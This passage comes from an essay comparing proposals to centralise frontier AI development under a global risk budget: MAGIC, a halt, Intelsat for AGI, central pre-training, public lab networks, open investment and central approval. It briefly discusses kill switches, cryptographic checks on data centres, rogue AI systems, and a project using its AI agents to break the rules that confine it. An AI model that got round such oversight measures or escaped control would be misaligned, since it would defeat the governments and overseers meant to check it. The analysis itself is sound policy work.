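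But a government can represent many people and still allow little variety. A coalition that represented 500 million voters might set one rule for what AI may discuss or help with, and apply it to every user in the world. Four companies would probably set different rules, and a user who disliked one company's rule could switch to another. If a joint project let many companies adapt and sell its models, customers would regain much of the access they had lost, but the project would still decide which models those companies could start from.

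## Designs between one project and many

Letting companies sell a joint project's models is one of several ways to centralise part of AI development and leave the rest to competitors. Existing proposals range from a single laboratory that does all frontier work to a central body that does none and only decides who may train a larger model. None was designed with a risk budget in mind, but under a binding budget, whoever could train and release frontier models would be using it.

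### One laboratory for all frontier work

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralised of these designs, in which one highly secure facility alone may develop advanced AI. Member countries would forbid all other training runs above 10^24 operations (the individual calculations that go into training a model) and make cloud-computing companies block them. Almost the whole risk budget would go to MAGIC, apart from an allowance for smaller models and those already in use.

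MAGIC's scientists would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to stronger models. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Miotti conceded in 2023 that experts didn't know how to show that an advanced system is safe. If they still don't, MAGIC might leave most of its 1% risk budget unused.

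The plan removes nearly all duplicated frontier work, but also much of the variety in research approaches. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. They mention a variant in which fewer than ten coordinated laboratories each choose their own scientific direction, with somewhat less security and control.

They pay more attention to keeping other developers out than to controlling MAGIC. Miotti adds a "kill switch" that would let world leaders halt training or withdraw a model, with regular drills to test it. But Miotti would also let MAGIC set the limit above which everyone else must stop. If MAGIC lowered that limit, outsiders would have trouble telling whether smaller models had become dangerous or MAGIC wanted to get rid of a competitor.

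MAGIC would have to lower the limit often in any case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^24 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^22 in 2026.

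MAGIC's safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. For example, its scientists might find a way to get the same ability from a smaller, more understandable model, and someone could use that technique to make the largest models much stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member countries. Vetting would protect secrets but leave outside critics with less to examine.

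### A joint project that opens after a halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stopping frontier development before anyone opens a joint project. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open models released in 2025, took about four and five times as many operations as the upper limit allows.

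People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable.

One possible condition for lifting the limits is a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Others are a record of solving alignment problems over several years, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Meeting them could take decades.

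During the halt, nobody could legally spend the risk budget on stronger models. Existing models and any secret projects would still use some of it. A ten-year budget might expire long before the halt ended, in which case governments would need a new one for the joint project. If governments lost any unused budget at the end of each period, they would have a reason to resume development early.

A halt ends open racing but moves the danger to secret projects and to countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Leaders might have little time to decide, because a country that left the agreement could quickly start using its existing chips. If the coalition had dismantled those chips and the industry that makes them, that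 country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate a halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium risk for harmful lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship. They rate a US national project as high risk in every category except misuse. These are the judgements of people who advocate a halt, though they acknowledge that it is not a complete strategy, since governments would still have to decide how development should resume.

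*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, compares seven ways to decide when members should relax a limit. One is to wait until a global project exists. Members could easily verify this condition, but it has little precedent and would limit their sovereignty. It would also reduce danger only indirectly, because the project would still have to work out when it was safe to go further. If the agreement required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the limit in place by staying out.

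Finke recommends a five-year agreement instead, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country that wanted to resume development would only have to reject every proposal and refuse the extension.

### A treaty organisation that hires companies

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, a consortium of governments set up to build a global satellite network. The founding members of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The organisation would own the models and hire one or more companies to build them.

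The organisation would spend most of the risk budget. Member countries would need its approval to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the proposed halt. They would also have to let inspectors check that such a model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, so the United States could block any of them but couldn't pass one without help. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, just over two-thirds. The United States could also reach two-thirds with the support of later investors, who may buy up to 23%, even if every other founder objected. Forethought's summary of the plan includes a requirement that would prevent this, that two-thirds of the founders also agree, but the draft treaty leaves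 it out.

Major decisions include which companies to hire, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. They also include limits on what the AI may value, so that it isn't loyal to one country or person. Starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States could order one alone, provided it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. Its partners would vote on deployment once the model was ready, after training had already used part of the risk budget.

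Physical checks would support the voting rules. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this, and suggests a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips. If any founder could use the kill switches alone, one government could stop the whole service.

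The author has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the plan, partly because AI may speed up its own development less than the plan assumed, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly, which Forethought values largely because it could slow down during a burst of very fast progress. The doubling of speed that METR estimated at Anthropic is substantial but far from the hundred-thousand-fold gain in software efficiency within a year that the plan treats as possible.

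*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) proposes a similar partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. Belfield models it on the F-35 fighter programme, which gives earlier access to allies that pay more but is notorious for delays and overspending. He ranks the partnership above private and national projects on five of seven qualities, including safety and resistance to misuse. The partnership ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility.

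The proposals disagree about China. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, while Forethought would invite China to invest but not make it a founder. The proposed halt can't work without China. An alliance that excludes it can end the race between the alliance's own companies, but not the race with China.

A shared project may even increase the number of developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that "bridge powers" pool work such as pre-training to reach the frontier themselves. A global budget would then have to cover one more developer, unless an existing one left.

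### Central pre-training and competing products

A narrower design would centralise only pre-training. One project would pre-train models and test them for catastrophic risks, doing only the later training that its tests and research required. More than five companies would then adapt the models, turn them into products and compete for customers. The project could not sell to the public, and overseers would check that it didn't use its AI for anything else, such as lobbying politicians. It could still overcharge the companies, which would have no other supplier, so governments might have to regulate its licence fees.

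The project and the companies would share the risk budget. If the project used 0.4%, six companies could have 0.1% each. A flaw from pre-training would appear in all six companies' products, so a regulator could count it once, against the project. The companies' shares would then cover only the risks they added.

The project could set the pace of pre-training without worrying about a competitor, at least in the countries that had agreed to the arrangement. But unless the regulator also limited the later stages of training, the companies would shift much of their race there. Those stages account for much of a model's ability, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed.

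The project would also have to decide who holds its models' weights. Giving them to six companies would create six more targets for thieves. If the project kept the weights and let companies adapt the models on the project's computers, it could see what each company was building and cut off any of them.

Even without customers, the project would have the strongest models before anyone else, along with AI agents to do its research, so it might be able to break the rules that confined it to pre-training. Supporters of the idea accept that nobody has yet worked out whether those rules could hold.

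### A network of public laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio argues for several laboratories that work together. He expects regulation to be imperfect and wants a "Plan B" in the form of AI that can defend people against a rogue system. Independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies would develop it, mostly with public money. An international umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. The laboratories would share results with one another but keep sensitive work from outsiders, and their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

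The network would work alongside commercial developers, so it would need its own part of the risk budget. If five laboratories each took 0.1%, half the budget would be left for companies. In return, the laboratories would avoid some of the waste of ordinary competition because, as non-profits, they would have fewer commercial reasons to withhold safety findings from one another.

The umbrella organisation could set a common pace for its members, but it would also have to track the companies' progress. Bengio wants defensive AI to be more intelligent than the rogue systems it may have to stop. If companies moved faster, the network would have to speed up too or become useless, so it could be drawn into the race it was meant to avoid.

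Bengio argues that if one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others could oppose it with systems at least as capable. As in the urn argument, this protection depends on defence keeping up with attack. Sharing keeps the laboratories at a similar level, which is a condition of Bengio's argument, but a flaw in a shared method could make several of their systems turn rogue together.

Spreading the laboratories across countries would also protect against political change. If one democracy collapsed, its new rulers wouldn't control the only advanced AI, though they could seize the laboratory in their own country. Any government could pressure a laboratory that depended on its money.

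### Shared ownership of private companies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to private companies and opening their ownership to investors worldwide. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, but says several would be closer to the present industry.

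Several companies would each spend their own share of the risk budget, whereas a single company would spend all of it, as a joint project would. The government would hold back the single company's competitors and let it buy them. In both cases, managers would set the pace largely for profit, although the host government could stop development until a company met the government's safety standards.

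Shared ownership might reduce racing. Bostrom points out that investors could buy shares in every company in case one of them eventually won the whole market. Someone who owned all the competitors equally would have little reason to care which succeeded. In the racing model, that indifference would mean lower enmity and so a lower risk of disaster. The real effect might be small, because managers make the decisions, and their pay and reputation depend on their own company.

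Foreign governments could also invest instead of competing. Bostrom doesn't expect this to persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today, but thinks it might make those projects less urgent.

Far fewer people could hold control than own shares. Bostrom illustrates the model with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If one share in every thousand carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, the owners of that 0.1% of shares would have just over half the votes. Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread. He argues that even an imperfect version would include more people than a US national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live outside the US.

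This argument is weaker against a project run by many governments. Bostrom's objections to such a project are mainly practical. Governments would take longer to set it up and would need enormous sums of money, and a staff drawn from many countries would make secrets harder to keep.

A binding budget could set investors against the regulator. If the regulator forbade a company to train new models for two years, the company's shares might lose much of their value. Its owners would by then include influential people in many countries. Bostrom counts on their influence to stop a government from seizing the company, but they could also use it to stop a regulator from enforcing the budget.

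### Several developers and one gatekeeper

The reverse arrangement would keep several developers and centralise only permission, so each company would need a central body's approval before any large increase in capability. OpenAI's proposed capability limits would also keep several developers but would rely on agreement among the companies.

Miotti's plan includes a version of central approval for models too small to fall under MAGIC's monopoly. If the computing power used to train a model fell between two limits, a company could train it only by convincing a regulator that the risk of extinction stayed below a level set by MAGIC. This comes closer to a risk budget than any of the other designs. But a limit for each model, like a monthly limit for each company, doesn't cap the total risk, so the regulator would also have to keep a running total.

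Belfield describes how governments could introduce such a system gradually. Companies would begin by notifying regulators of large training runs. Later they would have to submit evidence that a run was acceptably safe, and eventually they would have to wait for approval. Regulators could decide separately about release. An international agency would monitor national regulators, and countries without an approved system could not import the most advanced chips.

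The chips could help enforce the rules. Under one scheme that Belfield discusses, the chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Each party would then have a veto, and could block a useful run by mistake.

A central body could reduce risk by controlling which company takes each step up in capability first. Suppose a step carries a 0.2% risk for the first company to take it, but only 0.05% for a company that repeats it after learning from the first model's faults. If four companies take the step at once, they use 0.8 percentage points of the risk budget. If one goes first and the others wait, they use 0.35. The first company would gain a head start, so all four would compete to be chosen, and might do so by improving their safety records or by lobbying. Taking turns at going first would reduce the advantage.

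Almost everything else would stay duplicated, including dangerous tests and stores of weights. Companies could also reach a higher level through a series of steps too small to need approval, or through better algorithms, which a limit on computing wouldn't prevent. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh of the previous amount. To prevent similar leaps, they would restrict research as well as training. If rival companies were still in business, inspectors would have to supervise thousands of researchers with commercial reasons to find the next improvement.

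### When the rules can be withdrawn

All these designs depend on governments keeping promises after AI has made it more rewarding to break them. Finke's survey of earlier treaties includes several withdrawals. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice begun to leave the Paris climate agreement. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members don't recognise its departure.

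Finke would still allow a country to leave an AI agreement on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because a country outside the agreement might be about to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up.

Temporary agreements have a related problem. The draft Intelsat treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought favours a temporary arrangement because governments could design a better permanent one later, with AI's help. But if the project had effectively become a world government by then, the countries that controlled it would renegotiate from a far stronger position than when they signed, and might see no reason to share power again.

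Physical checks are harder to withdraw than votes. Bostrom suggests giving cryptographic keys to a group of countries and having data centres run only while enough of them keep sending signed messages. If five of nine countries had to send messages, any five could shut the data centres down by withholding theirs, but four could not. A project could escape this check by building new data centres that don't require the messages. Dividing the model's weights among members also gives less protection once the project combines the pieces to run the model.

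The damage from a broken promise would depend on what other developers could still do. If the country hosting MAGIC took it over, no other frontier developer might be left to resist. If a powerful government abolished the body that approved capability increases, several companies would remain, and each could check the others' power. But they could also start racing and push total risk far above 1%. With central pre-training, companies that held the weights could keep using their current models, but only the project could make the next model.

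The table compares the designs on the assumption that members keep to the rules.

| Design | Duplication | Racing | Auditing | Single points of failure | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Very little at the frontier | Ends among members | One site, with no rival for comparison | One project and one store of weights | One project, which also sets everyone else's limit |
| Global project after a halt | None at the frontier during the halt, little afterwards | Moves to secret projects and outsiders | Inspectors must track chips and researchers worldwide | Few during the halt, then the project itself | The United States and China at first, then the project |
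| Intelsat for AGI | Little, unless it hires several companies | Ends between most members' companies, continues with outsiders | One main project, watched by several governments | One main project, with computers and weights spread among members | An American majority that needs partners for major decisions |
| Central pre-training | Later training and products | Moves to later training | The project and every company it licenses | One base model behind every product | The project controls the supply of models |
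| Network of public laboratories | Several laboratories as well as existing companies | Weak inside the network, which must still keep up with companies | Common standards and several sites to compare | Few, unless the laboratories share a flaw | Spread among laboratories that depend on public money |
| Open investment, one company | Little | Ends at home, continues with foreign rivals | One company, with investors who may resist limits | The company | Managers, holders of high-vote shares and the host government |
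| Open investment, several companies | Much as today | Continues, perhaps less intensely | Several companies to compare | Few | Several companies under one host government |
| Central approval | Almost everything except permission | Limited at each large step, continues in between | Every company, with results to compare | The approving body | Several companies, though the approving body can favour one |
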